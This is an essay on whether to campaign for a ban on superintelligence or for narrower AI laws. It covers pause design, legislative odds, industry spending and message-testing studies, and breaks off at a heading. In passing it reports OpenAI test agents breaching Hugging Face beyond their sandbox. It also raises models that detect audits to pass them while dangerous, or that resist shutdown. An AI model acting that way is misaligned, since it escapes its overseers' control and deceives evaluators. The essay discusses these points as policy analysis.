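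Legislators can also prevent a jump by ending the pause gradually. If they raised the compute limit in steps and required safety tests after each one, companies couldn't use all their spare chips at once. This works only while governments can enforce the limit. Bostrom's worst case is a pause that lasts until people can build dangerous AI on ordinary home computers, at which point no government could control what happened next.

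### Research by less careful developers

A ban that stopped only careful developers could leave superintelligence to careless ones. Suppose a careful company would have a 5% chance of causing extinction and a careless one a 15% chance. A law that stops the careful company lowers the overall risk only if it has more than a two-in-three chance of also stopping the careless one. At exactly two in three, the careless company would still have a one-in-three chance of going ahead, and a third of 15% is 5%, the same risk as without the law.

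Researchers are most likely to move abroad when one country acts alone, when other countries have plenty of chips, and when a small team can do the work. They are much less likely to move if the countries that make advanced chips stop selling them to anyone who avoids the rules. A ban could also be worthwhile if the careless developers were many years behind, because governments could use the time to reach an agreement. If those developers were six months behind, a ban would probably just replace one developer with a more careless one.

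Under an international agreement, each country might suspect the others of running secret projects and start one of its own, or wrongly accuse a rival and cause a crisis. Good inspections would make both less likely. For a short pause, inspectors would mainly have to check that the largest data centres were idle. Bostrom thinks the United States and China might manage a pause like this if their projects were about equally advanced.

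### Rules that make AI less safe

A badly designed safety law can make companies spend their time on forms instead of on reducing the danger. A long pause would also leave people exposed to threats from existing AI, such as cyberattacks, that a better model might have helped them resist. Drafters can avoid some of this harm by exempting defensive work, but they would then have to stop companies from passing off work on more capable models as defensive.

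Timing is harder to get right. If a pause comes years before AI is dangerous, the public may decide it was pointless and refuse to support another when one is needed. Campaigners who predict a catastrophe that doesn't happen could also lose credibility. But if governments wait until the danger is obvious, they may not have time to find the chips, train inspectors and negotiate.

Bostrom wants a short pause late in development and MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades, but they could both support preparing now. Neither is possible on short notice unless governments already know where the chips are and can check how they are used. Building that capacity early and using it later would reduce the risk of pausing too soon, though it wouldn't reduce the worry about government power.

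### Why consumer protections carry fewer of these risks

A law against sexual deepfakes protects American girls from their classmates whether or not China has the same law. It doesn't delay any cures, and the police can enforce it without inspecting the world's data centres. Congress can amend a badly drafted law the next year, and nothing dangerous will have built up in the meantime.

Some consumer protections have smaller versions of the same problems. Age checks for chatbots can force adults to reveal their identities. Audits of hiring software are harder for small companies to afford, and strict rules on medical AI could keep a useful tool from patients. A badly written deepfake law could give officials a way to punish satire. These problems are good reasons to draft the laws carefully, but they don't affect the balance of power between countries or the survival of humanity.

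A ban on superintelligence could do far more good or far more harm than a deepfake law. Suppose a ban has a 60% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. On average, it lowers the risk by 0.02 points, saving about 1.7 million lives in expectation. If the probabilities were reversed, it would cause about 1.7 million deaths in expectation. Knowing how many lives are at stake doesn't help decide which estimate is right, because a higher number increases the possible benefit and the possible harm equally.

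Legislators should therefore want much better evidence about how a ban would work than they need for a deepfake law. They have no reason to delay the deepfake law while they look for that evidence, unless the two measures compete for the same time or political support. But consumer protections can't replace a rule on superintelligence, since most would do almost nothing to prevent a loss of control over AI.

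The objections also apply to some development rules more than others. Nearly all of them apply to a permanent national ban, but hardly any apply to a rule that makes companies report serious incidents, as Triolo thinks the channel with China would require. Such a rule wouldn't slow research much or give a rival the lead, and it would still be useful if superintelligence turned out to be decades away.

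## Whether narrower rules achieve more because they can pass

Congress might pass a rule that makes companies report serious incidents, which gives that rule another advantage over a ban on superintelligence. Someone can accept everything advocates say about extinction and still object that a modest law in force does more good than an ambitious one that never passes. This objection is about *tractability*, or how much progress on a problem a given effort is likely to produce. It holds only if narrow rules do pass and the ones that pass reduce the danger that worries advocates. Legislators have passed plenty of narrow AI rules, but most of them have little to do with superintelligence.

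### Narrow laws that have passed

| Law | Became law | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's rule on hiring software | 2021 | Employers get a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools and publish a summary |
| EU AI Act | 2024 | Developers of the largest general-purpose models test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |
| Illinois's law on AI in employment | 2024 | Employers tell workers when AI helps make decisions about them, and may not use AI that discriminates |
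| Take It Down Act (United States) | May 2025 | Nobody may publish sexual images of a person without consent, including AI fakes, and platforms remove them within 48 hours of a request |
| California's frontier law, SB 53 | September 2025 | Large frontier developers publish safety plans, report critical incidents and may not punish whistleblowers |
| California's companion chatbot law, SB 243 | October 2025 | Chatbot makers have a plan for users who talk about suicide, and remind children that they are talking to a machine |
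| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | Large frontier developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours |

The laws on deepfakes, chatbots and hiring are use rules. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules for large models come closer to development rules, because they impose duties on the companies that train frontier models. But none of them limits how capable those models may be.

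The best example for this objection is the Take It Down Act, which the House passed 409 to 2 and President Trump signed. Few politicians want to defend sexual deepfakes, and banning them costs most large companies little money.

Other narrow bills have done much worse. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) lists Senate bills on deceptive AI in elections, political advertising, high-risk AI and personal data. All had bipartisan support, but none became law. Colorado passed a broad law against AI discrimination in 2024, then postponed it before it took effect. Screening synthetic DNA orders is cheap and experts have supported it for years, but by mid-2026 no American law required it.

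The frontier laws also became weaker before they were enacted. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers to get independent audits and to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed Wiener's SB 53, which required neither. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act after legislators agreed to cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Wiener's experience supports the objection, since only his weaker bill became law. But a comparison with a ban should use the version of a narrow law that is likely to pass.

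### The superintelligence bill after the midterms

The Sanders–Casar bill has not moved since September. The Standard reports that the House version is with the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform and the Senate version is with the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to start again after 3 January 2027. Sanders intends to do so, and told NPR that he would introduce several AI bills next year and that he also wants a ban on superintelligence (McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*).

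The new Congress will be friendlier to regulation. Democrats won both chambers in November and will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, as Smith and Worcester (2026), in *Senate Democrats reelect Schumer as leader, turning back Van Hollen challenge*, report. But the people who will lead it haven't made a ban their priority:

- **Chuck Schumer** will be Senate majority leader. His spokeswoman promised "comprehensive legislation" on the risks to national security, workers and consumers, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.
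- **Hakeem Jeffries**, the Democrats' choice for Speaker of the House, said in September that lawmakers must "act urgently" on AI (ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026)). That could describe almost any bill.
- **Chris Van Hollen** lost the leadership vote to Schumer by 38 to 12. Sanders supported him, yet his AI plan centred on independent evaluation of leading companies and on liability, according to Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*. He promised basic safety legislation within 100 days.

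Senator Hickenlooper (2026) went further in a letter to both candidates, asking for third-party evaluation and clear rules on accountability and suggesting that the Senate "consider banning Recursive Self-Improvement". Wilkins (2026) notes in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that support for the full Sanders–Casar bill among moderate Democrats is uncertain.

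Hindustan Times' *Trump says he will be ‘Mr Veto’* explains that most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so even if Democrats were united, they would need at least four Republicans to pass the bill. Schumer has mentioned *reconciliation*, a procedure that needs only a simple majority, but it is for taxes and spending, and a ban on training AI models would almost certainly not qualify.

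The president could then veto the bill. Overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber, including at least 11 Republicans in the Senate. Trump has vetoed 12 bills across his two terms and Congress has overridden one, according to Outlook India's *Trump’s ‘Mr Veto’ Strategy*.

Trump would very probably veto this bill. He told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", although Common Dreams points out that he seemed to use the word as a new name for AI in general. Licensing is central to the bill, and The Standard reports that Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models. Sanders hasn't given up on him, telling NPR that Trump "changes his mind every day".

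The White House prefers voluntary commitments. In September Trump signed an accord on AI with Altman, Amodei, Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia. The accord relies largely on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. A company that ignored the accord would not be breaking the law.

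Trump has left more room for narrow bills. He vowed on 20 November to veto what Democrats send him, then said the threat could lead to deals, with healthcare as his main example (Cyprus Mail's *Trump says Democrats facing veto power should work with him* (2026)). On AI, his administration asked Congress in a March legislative framework to protect children, prevent rises in electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use the technology. Owen Daniels, a policy analyst at Georgetown University quoted by WPXI, thinks Democrats might do well to align their proposals with this list. Almost everything on it is an everyday concern, so the bills Trump is most likely to sign are among those that would do least about superintelligence.

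### Money from the AI industry

Two networks of political groups spent heavily on AI policy in the midterms. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives their results:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent backers | Venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and other technology investors | Amodei and other AI safety advocates |
| Goal | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
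| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The success rates are weak evidence of which message voters liked, because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats. NDTV Profit describes both networks as enthusiastic promoters of AI. Public First's best-known funder rejects even a pause, so advocates of a ban can't assume that its money will help them.

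Narrow rules attract opposition too. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, writes that industry groups aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Leading the Future spent $8 million to help defeat Alex Bores in a congressional primary. Bores wrote the RAISE Act, which requires companies to publish plans and report incidents. If those requirements are enough to draw $8 million in spending against the act's author, weakening a proposal doesn't stop the industry from opposing it.

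The groups' influence may have peaked. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported in October that they were changing tactics after a backlash in both parties. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reported that a group linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Wiener, whose first AI safety bill the industry fought, will now be in Congress.

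### Comparing a ban with a narrow law

A campaign with limited money can compare its options by multiplying two numbers:

gain = (increase in the chance that the law passes) × (cut in extinction risk if it does)

Suppose a year of campaigning raises a ban's chance of passing by 0.1 percentage points, and the ban would cut the risk of extinction by 2 points. The campaign then reduces the expected risk by 0.001 × 0.02, or 2 × 10^-5. If the same effort would raise a narrow law's chance by 30 points, and that law would cut the risk by 0.02 points, the expected reduction is 0.3 × 0.0002, or 6 × 10^-5, three times as much.

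With 8.3 billion people alive, the ban campaign saves about 166,000 lives in expectation and the narrow one about 498,000. The ban would do 100 times as much good as the narrow law if it passed, but the effort raises the narrow law's chance of passing by 300 times as much as it raises the ban's.

Suppose the ban has a 20% chance of winning a majority in both chambers, then a 20% chance of getting 60 votes in the Senate, then a 5% chance of getting past the president. Its overall chance of becoming law is 0.2%. A very successful campaign that raised the first figure to 30% would raise the overall chance only to 0.3%. All four inputs are invented, but a gain as small as 0.1 percentage points is plausible for a bill that has to clear several obstacles.

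Fairly small changes to the inputs reverse the result:

| Change to the example | Gain from the ban campaign | Gain from the narrow campaign |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2 × 10^-5 | **6 × 10^-5** |
| Campaign raises the ban's chance by 0.5 points | **10 × 10^-5** | 6 × 10^-5 |
| Ban would cut the risk by 10 points | **10 × 10^-5** | 6 × 10^-5 |
| Narrow law would cut the risk by 0.005 points | **2 × 10^-5** | 1.5 × 10^-5 |
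| Narrow law would probably pass anyway, so the campaign adds 5 points | **2 × 10^-5** | 1 × 10^-5 |
| Ban has a 40% chance of raising the risk by 2 points instead of lowering it | 0.4 × 10^-5 | **6 × 10^-5** |

It is easy to overlook that a popular narrow law might pass without a campaign. The campaign's value depends on how much it raises the law's chance of passing, not on how high that chance already is. By the time the House voted on the Take It Down Act, for example, another lobbyist would have made almost no difference.

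A half-point gain for the ban is also more plausible than it looks, because a disaster could change what Congress will accept. If there is a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe before 2029 that most people survive, and years of campaigning would make a ban 5 points more likely afterwards, that alone adds 0.5 points. On this view, advocates are preparing a bill for the day when legislators want one. The strategy is respectable, but it relies on a warning arriving before it is too late, and advocates themselves tell other people not to count on that.

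The calculation includes only the risk of extinction. A narrow law may also prevent fraud or discrimination, and those benefits are much more certain.

### What strong political will might buy

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, has estimated how much the risk of AI takeover depends on political will. In what he calls Plan D, which is roughly today's situation, perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to put safety measures in place. He tentatively put the risk at 45% in that case. His estimate was 7% for Plan A, in which countries agree to slow down AI development and enforce the agreement. He now expects political will to reduce the risk by less than these figures suggest.

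His original figures imply a cut of 38 points, 19 times what the worked example assumed for a ban. That raises the ban campaign's gain to 38 × 10^-5, more than six times that of the narrow law. The two campaigns would be level if the cut were 6 points, so his revision doesn't necessarily change the ranking.

But an enforced international agreement like Plan A is much harder to get than an American statute. If a campaign raised its chance by 0.01 percentage points instead of 0.1, the gain would be 3.8 × 10^-5 and the narrow law would be ahead again. Someone who believes Greenblatt's estimates should probably value narrow laws more highly too. If one law took the world a hundredth of the way from Plan D to Plan A, it would cut the risk by 0.38 points, and the narrow campaign would win by three to one, as it did at first. Greenblatt's figures also measure the risk of takeover, which some or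 all people might survive.

So his estimates give good reason to think politics matters a great deal, but they don't help much in choosing which law to campaign for. That choice depends on how much each law would change what companies and governments do, which means looking at the rules individually.

### Which narrow rules would reduce the risk of losing control

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were far from superintelligent, so the breach is a useful test of proposed rules. A rule that would have made no difference then is unlikely to help much with a more capable system.

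A deepfake ban fails this test because it governs what people publish. Even perfect enforcement would not have changed how OpenAI's test went. The ban is worth having because it protects girls, but it barely reduces extinction risk, so even a very high chance of passing leaves its value in the calculation above close to zero.

Child-safety duties do slightly better. To obey them, a company has to find out how its chatbot behaves in long conversations with vulnerable people and then reliably change that behaviour, which is a small exercise in alignment. Some of the staff and methods could be useful elsewhere, but the duties apply to products the public uses, not to tests inside a laboratory.

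New York City's bias audits compare how often a hiring tool selects applicants of different races and sexes, so they provide no information about hacking. When researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and Data & Society checked 391 employers, they found published audits from only 18. Under the city's law, employers decide whether their use of a tool is important enough to be covered. A frontier audit law that let laboratories decide which models were dangerous enough to audit could fail in the same way.

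Limits on data centres are harder to judge, because the phrase covers very different laws. Many voters want to stop data centres from raising their electricity bills, and in November they passed dozens of local restrictions. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) counts more than 40 successful measures, while Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, counts about 33. Making a company pay for its own power leaves it free to train whatever it likes. Refusing it permission to build could slow training, but the company can usually build in another county or country.

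The federal bill closest to passing, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, might even speed AI up. The Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance it. Crowell & Moring says the bill would protect people who pay electricity bills and change the federal permitting process. If the new process gets power lines and power plants built faster, AI companies will be among those that benefit. A nationwide cap on new data centres would slow AI down, but it would not be a narrow rule.

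California's law didn't cover the July breach, but the incident reporting rule in Senator Maria Cantwell's proposed framework would. It asks developers to report promptly when they lose control of autonomous agents. Under a rule like that, a regulator would have received a report each time OpenAI lost control of its agents in testing, and could have looked for a pattern. But a company can report only what it has noticed, and OpenAI learned of the breach from the victim. Reports also lower the risk only if someone with the power to act reads them.

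Independent audits could have found the problem beforehand. An auditor doesn't need to understand a superintelligence to notice that a hacking test has a route to the internet, or that nobody is watching the alerts. Audits are therefore probably the most useful rule on the list while AI is still roughly at its present level. They become less reliable as models improve, because a model that can tell when someone is testing it could pass an audit and still be dangerous. WPXI quotes Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, who supports compulsory audits for every frontier developer but says oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful.

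Whistleblower protection costs very little and can expose problems that no auditor thought to ask about. Such protection would have helped in July if an employee had known the test was unsafe but had been afraid to say so. It doesn't help when everyone at the company makes the same mistake. It could be most valuable later, because an international ban would rely on insiders to reveal secret projects.

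The tractability objection is therefore strong for reporting rules, audits and whistleblower protection, but very weak for the deepfake and hiring laws that have been easiest to pass. People who want those laws have good reasons unrelated to extinction and don't need the tractability argument.

### Whether small laws lead to larger ones

The calculation treated each law as separate, but passing one can change the chances of passing another. Supporters of narrow rules often say that these make broader rules easier to pass later. Some advocates of a ban fear that a small law would instead satisfy the public and let legislators move on.

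The ozone treaties are a good example of weak agreements leading to stronger ones. In 1985 countries signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Two years later the Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs. In 1990 they agreed to stop using them by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. In 1985, a treaty to abolish CFCs within about a decade would have seemed hopeless.

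In the 1950s and early 1960s, parents worried about radioactive fallout from nuclear tests in milk and in their children's teeth. A 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which stopped most of the fallout. Public concern faded, and the United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground, each carrying out more tests after the treaty than before it. A treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature only in 1996 and has still not entered into force.

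Neither case is conclusive. Scientists announced the hole in the ozone layer two months after the Vienna Convention, and chemical companies found substitutes for CFCs, so the first treaty was only partly responsible for what followed. In 1963 the two governments couldn't agree on the inspections that a full test ban needed, so it isn't clear that the smaller treaty prevented a larger one.

After the Vienna Convention, scientists kept measuring the ozone layer and countries kept meeting to discuss the results, so everyone could see that the problem remained. The 1963 test ban treaty removed the part of the nuclear problem that ordinary people noticed, but the arms race continued. Incident reports and audits resemble the ozone treaties because they would keep producing evidence about frontier AI. A package on deepfakes and children's chatbots is more like the test ban, because it would remove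 harms that people can see, and legislators might then feel that they had dealt with AI.

When ChatGPT appeared, the EU AI Act was already under way, so European legislators could add rules for general-purpose models to it. Without an existing bill, those rules would probably have taken years longer. In the US, by contrast, Schumer responded to the alarm of 2023 with nine private forums. They led to a roadmap that recommended at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defence, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid*. Hickok and Rotenberg say the roadmap contained little about guardrails.

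These effects can outweigh everything else in the calculation. If passing the narrow law made a later ban one percentage point more likely, it would add 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.02, or 6 × 10^-5, to the value of the narrow campaign, doubling it. If passing the law made a ban one point less likely, the campaign's entire benefit would disappear.

If a ban has only a 0.2% chance of passing, though, small laws can't lower that chance by a full percentage point. The fear that small laws will displace a ban makes sense only for someone who thinks a ban has a real chance, perhaps after a disaster or under the next president.

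A bill that never passes can also help narrower laws pass by widening the *Overton window*, the range of policies legislators feel able to support in public. Crowell & Moring reports that Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed has built his own AI framework on the Sanders–Casar proposal. Representative Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor of the bill, plans a separate one against models capable of recursive self-improvement, which would apply until federal guardrails are in place. If the campaign for a ban made the narrow law in the example 20 percentage points more likely, the campaign would gain another 4 × 10^-5, matching the campaign for the narrow law. Nobody has measured this effect, and an extreme demand can also make moderate ones look suspicious.

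The clearest way for a small law to do harm is by preempting stronger state laws. WPXI reports that lawmakers haven't agreed on whether federal rules should override state ones. Suppose a weak federal audit law would cut the risk of extinction by 0.02 points but cancel state laws that would have cut it by 0.03. Passing it would make people less safe, so an advocate can support audits and still oppose a particular audit bill.

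### Transparency and audits as the next step

Many people in this debate take a position between a ban and consumer protection. They want Congress to begin with mandatory transparency and independent audits for frontier developers, and to decide on stricter limits later. Hickenlooper's letter puts evaluation first and presents a ban on recursive self-improvement as something to consider. Amodei's plan also begins with outside evaluators.

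The best argument for narrower rules is that audits are useful whether superintelligence is near or far. If it is decades away, audits still catch careless tests. If it is close, governments need people inside the laboratories who can warn them, and would need the same people to enforce a ban. METR needed Anthropic's permission to examine the company's private data, but a law could give auditors the right to see such data.

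Audits also have a realistic chance in Congress. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, told WFTV that he hoped the parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk". Purser sees "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress, partly because the states are passing their own laws. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in June. It would require incident reports, independent audits and regular safety assessments, and it has 11 co-sponsors from both parties.

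Someone who expects superintelligence in 2027 will find this plan too slow. An audit law might pass in 2027, take effect in 2028 and produce its first reports in 2029. The campaign group Irreplaceable, which wants to halt all frontier AI development, would put the pause first. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that Congress moves slowly and that a pause would give it time to write good laws. Congress probably would write better laws with more time, but it would also have to pass the pause, which would need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, just as an audit law would.

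Audits could also give false comfort. A laboratory can advertise that it passed, and a legislator who voted for audits can say the problem is under control. False comfort is much less likely if auditors publish their findings and a bad result has consequences. Under SB 53, however, a company that describes a serious danger in its own safety plan may generally continue training.

The FRONTIER Act goes further than its moderate reputation suggests. According to Crowell & Moring, it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". It also has Republican support that the Sanders–Casar bill lacks. However, it would stop only one model at a time, and only when the danger was already close, which may be too late for a system that can resist shutdown. The decision would also rest with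 a cabinet member whom the president, Donald Trump until January 2029, can dismiss.

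## Whether to campaign on extinction or on harms voters already feel

Few legislators would let a cabinet secretary suspend a frontier model unless they believed such models could cause a catastrophe. Campaigners who want strict rules disagree about how to convince them. Some would tell legislators and voters plainly that superintelligence could kill everyone. Others would start with jobs, children and electricity bills, because people already worry about those.

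The two groups can agree about which harm is worse. Someone who considers extinction by far the greatest danger might still talk mostly about children's chatbots if that seemed the quickest way to pass a law.

### The case for talking about extinction

Soares thinks people who fear superintelligence make a mistake when they campaign on job losses, AI-assisted terrorism or the water that data centres use. He gives four reasons:

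1. It isn't honest, and people tend to notice. When campaigners argue about a problem they consider secondary, their arguments don't quite add up, so listeners decide that they are confused or hiding something.
2. It is probably unnecessary, because officials take the real argument better than campaigners expect. Soares describes dinners where guests brought up AI-assisted terrorism and an elected official replied that he was more worried about self-improving AI wiping out humanity, possibly within three years.
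3. The remedies differ. A law that works against deepfakes, or even against bioterrorism, won't stop a company from building superintelligence.
4. There may not be time to start with familiar problems and lead people up to superintelligence over many years.

The third reason is the strongest, at least for deepfake bans, which barely reduce the risk of extinction. The first applies only to campaigners who hide their main worry, not to someone who says openly that they fear extinction most and also want safer chatbots. The second relies on Soares's own conversations, and politicians who have dinner with him are probably more open to his views than most politicians are. He also admits that he and Yudkowsky have no special expertise in politics.

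Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's current strategy, is even more confident that politicians will listen. He divides a campaign into four steps: getting people's attention, informing them, persuading them to care, and getting them to act. ControlAI mostly skips persuasion because Alfour thinks it is the easiest step. In his experience, most legislators have never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction, but they care once they learn about it because they want to stay alive like everybody else. He thinks policy groups that soften their message to fit the Overton window are worrying about objections from politicians who mostly haven't heard the argument yet.

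If Alfour is right, a short briefing should often be enough to change a politician's public position. ControlAI has tried this in Britain.

### ControlAI's record in Britain

ControlAI began with short campaigns in 2023 and 2024 on the international AI summit at Bletchley Park, the EU AI Act and deepfakes. Extinction was one of several topics it talked about. Alfour found it hard to tell how much these campaigns had achieved.

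The deepfake campaign also led to an argument about candour. Oliver Habryka, a critic from within the AI safety community, called the campaign misleading. He said it used cherry-picked statistics to exaggerate the problem, and guessed that ControlAI's real aim was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that the campaign had misled anyone and said the full arguments were in a report behind the public web page. Neither man produced evidence about ControlAI's motives, but Habryka's suspicion supports Soares's first reason: when people know that a group mainly fears superintelligence, they may doubt its sincerity about everything else.

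In December 2024 ControlAI changed its approach and began asking British legislators for meetings about extinction. According to an assessment by lgonza and a co-author, about three full-time staff, who started without any contacts in Parliament, had held more than 160 meetings by 5 May 2026, and 125 legislators had signed ControlAI's statement. Of these, 93 were at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 were in devolved legislatures. About half of the politicians who didn't already support the campaign signed after a briefing. British subscribers also sent more than 10,000 emails, which produced only an estimated five to ten signatures.

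This is good evidence that many politicians will listen to the extinction argument and put their names to something afterwards. Half is a high success rate, although politicians who accept a meeting are probably more interested than those who ignore the invitation.

The statement is much milder than ControlAI's own plan. Signatories acknowledge that leading scientists and chief executives have called the risk of extinction a global priority. They agree that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They ask Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI, but they don't call for a ban. A politician who thinks extinction very unlikely and wants only compulsory safety tests could still sign.

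lgonza's assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it among the fastest and most efficient. The comparison comes from collaborators. Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI could comment on a draft. The authors declare this conflict of interest and publish their figures, from which it is easy to work out how many signatures each campaign gathered in a year:

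| Campaign | Signatures | Time | Signatures per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, all legislatures | 125 | 16 months | 94 |
| ControlAI, Westminster only | 93 | 16 months | 70 |
| People's Pledge (for a referendum on EU membership) | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
| Zero Hour (for a climate and nature bill) | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 |
| The Big Ask (for a climate change law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |

ControlAI did well for three people campaigning on an unfamiliar issue, though it did better than the People's Pledge only if members of devolved legislatures are counted. The Big Ask gathered signatures faster, but Friends of the Earth, which ran it, had at least 120 staff. It also asked MPs only to sign a parliamentary motion, which commits them to very little.

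The Big Ask also led to a law. The government announced a climate change bill 18 months after the campaign began, and Parliament passed it in 2008. After 16 months, ControlAI's campaign had led to two debates in the House of Lords and an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment, which had 11 co-sponsors from three parties, would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. The Commons had not considered the amendment by May.

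Critics think the signatures mean little. Earlier in 2026, when ControlAI had 112 signatures, one critic counted only 35 from the 650 MPs in the Commons. He picked five of those 35 at random and searched for what they had said about AI. One had given a speech on the dangers of superintelligence. He found either nothing or comments about deepfakes, sexualised images and data centres from the other four. He doubted that any MP considered an AI takeover one of their five most important issues. Another critic argued that information may be enough to get a politician to sign a vague statement, but passing a law that costs companies a fortune requires politicians who are really convinced.

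Alfour replies that he wants politicians to take a series of public steps, each harder than the one before. The shutdown amendment fits this description because its sponsors are backing a specific legal power. But ControlAI's signatories include few of the people who control British legislation. AI companies and their allies had at least 530 meetings with ministers about AI between late 2024 and the end of 2025, while ControlAI had about one. So far, its record is much better evidence that politicians will listen than that they are easy to persuade to act.

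### Starting from jobs, children and data centres

A politician who accepts the argument about extinction may still do nothing if no voters are asking for action. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for a broader movement that could put pressure on politicians. It describes a March 2026 protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's offices, which drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people in a city famous for protest. By then, hundreds of community groups across the United States were organising against data centres.

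Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that AI safety advocates will never match the industry's money and influence unless they join forces with people who have other grievances. He thinks the people AI has already hurt will fight hardest. He attributes worries about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres to a single cause, a few billionaires who are gaining enormous power and answer to nobody. People who fear superintelligence are also worried about those billionaires' companies.

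John Sherman, a former television producer who now runs the AI Risk Network, says extinction is his main concern but that campaigners must "take side roads to get to the destination". Soares's charge of dishonesty doesn't apply to him because he says this in public.

Organisers also hope that a broad movement would give frightened people something peaceful to do. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old for allegedly throwing a petrol bomb at Altman's house. He had reportedly written online about the risk of extinction from AI. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer points out that decades of dire climate warnings have not produced the violence one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people. One arrest can't show whether talk of extinction makes violence more likely, but campaigners who believe everyone may die have good reason to choose their words carefully. The Center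 for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the remark.

Some groups have already combined the two messages. In February 2026 PauseAI marched through London with Pull the Plug, a group focused on AI's existing harms. The march was small, with about 300 people, roughly half from each group, but *One year of PauseAI UK* calls it a great success for coalition building.

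### Tests of which messages work

The best evidence for starting with familiar harms comes from tests that compare messages directly. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes. They tested the messages with 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. This method forces people to choose, whereas ordinary rating scales let them call everything very important.

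Jobs scored highest and children second. Weapons of mass destruction scored modestly, while inequality, mental health and existential risk scored lower, with existential risk last.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons for this. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers that nobody they know has experienced. A parent can easily imagine a lonely teenager who trusts a chatbot too much, but a machine takeover resembles nothing in ordinary life. Nuclear war is hard for this theory to explain, because the 1983 film *The Day After* moved many people even though no nuclear war had happened. The researchers answer that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many had lived through the Second World War.

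The results have some limits:

- Three messages are a small sample of what a campaign might say about a theme. One odd message about an AI therapist dragged down the whole average for mental health, and poor wording could have hurt existential risk too.
- The researchers wanted to know what would make people sign petitions or contact a representative, but they measured which messages people found compelling. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics. Many saw retraining as their own responsibility.
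- Existential risk was not last in every group. It came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract calls it the lowest theme "across all demographics". Transformer repeats this error, and also describes the test as a ranking of the public's concerns.

A randomised trial by Social Change Lab, a British organisation that researches social movements, more directly measured willingness to act. More than a quarter of the 3,467 British adults in the trial signed a real petition for AI regulation. On a scale where environmental harms scored 100, jobs scored 58 and human extinction 14. The two studies differ on which message is best, but extinction ranked last in both.

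Campaigners may be able to improve the extinction message. In the experiment behind *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, the most compelling story was about one identifiable victim of an AI-designed nerve agent. It was the only hypothetical story in the comparison; the others came from news reports. People can therefore respond strongly to a harm that has not happened yet, if they can picture someone suffering it. Picturing a victim is easier with a nerve agent than with the death of all humans.

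### Anton Leicht's objection to a broad coalition

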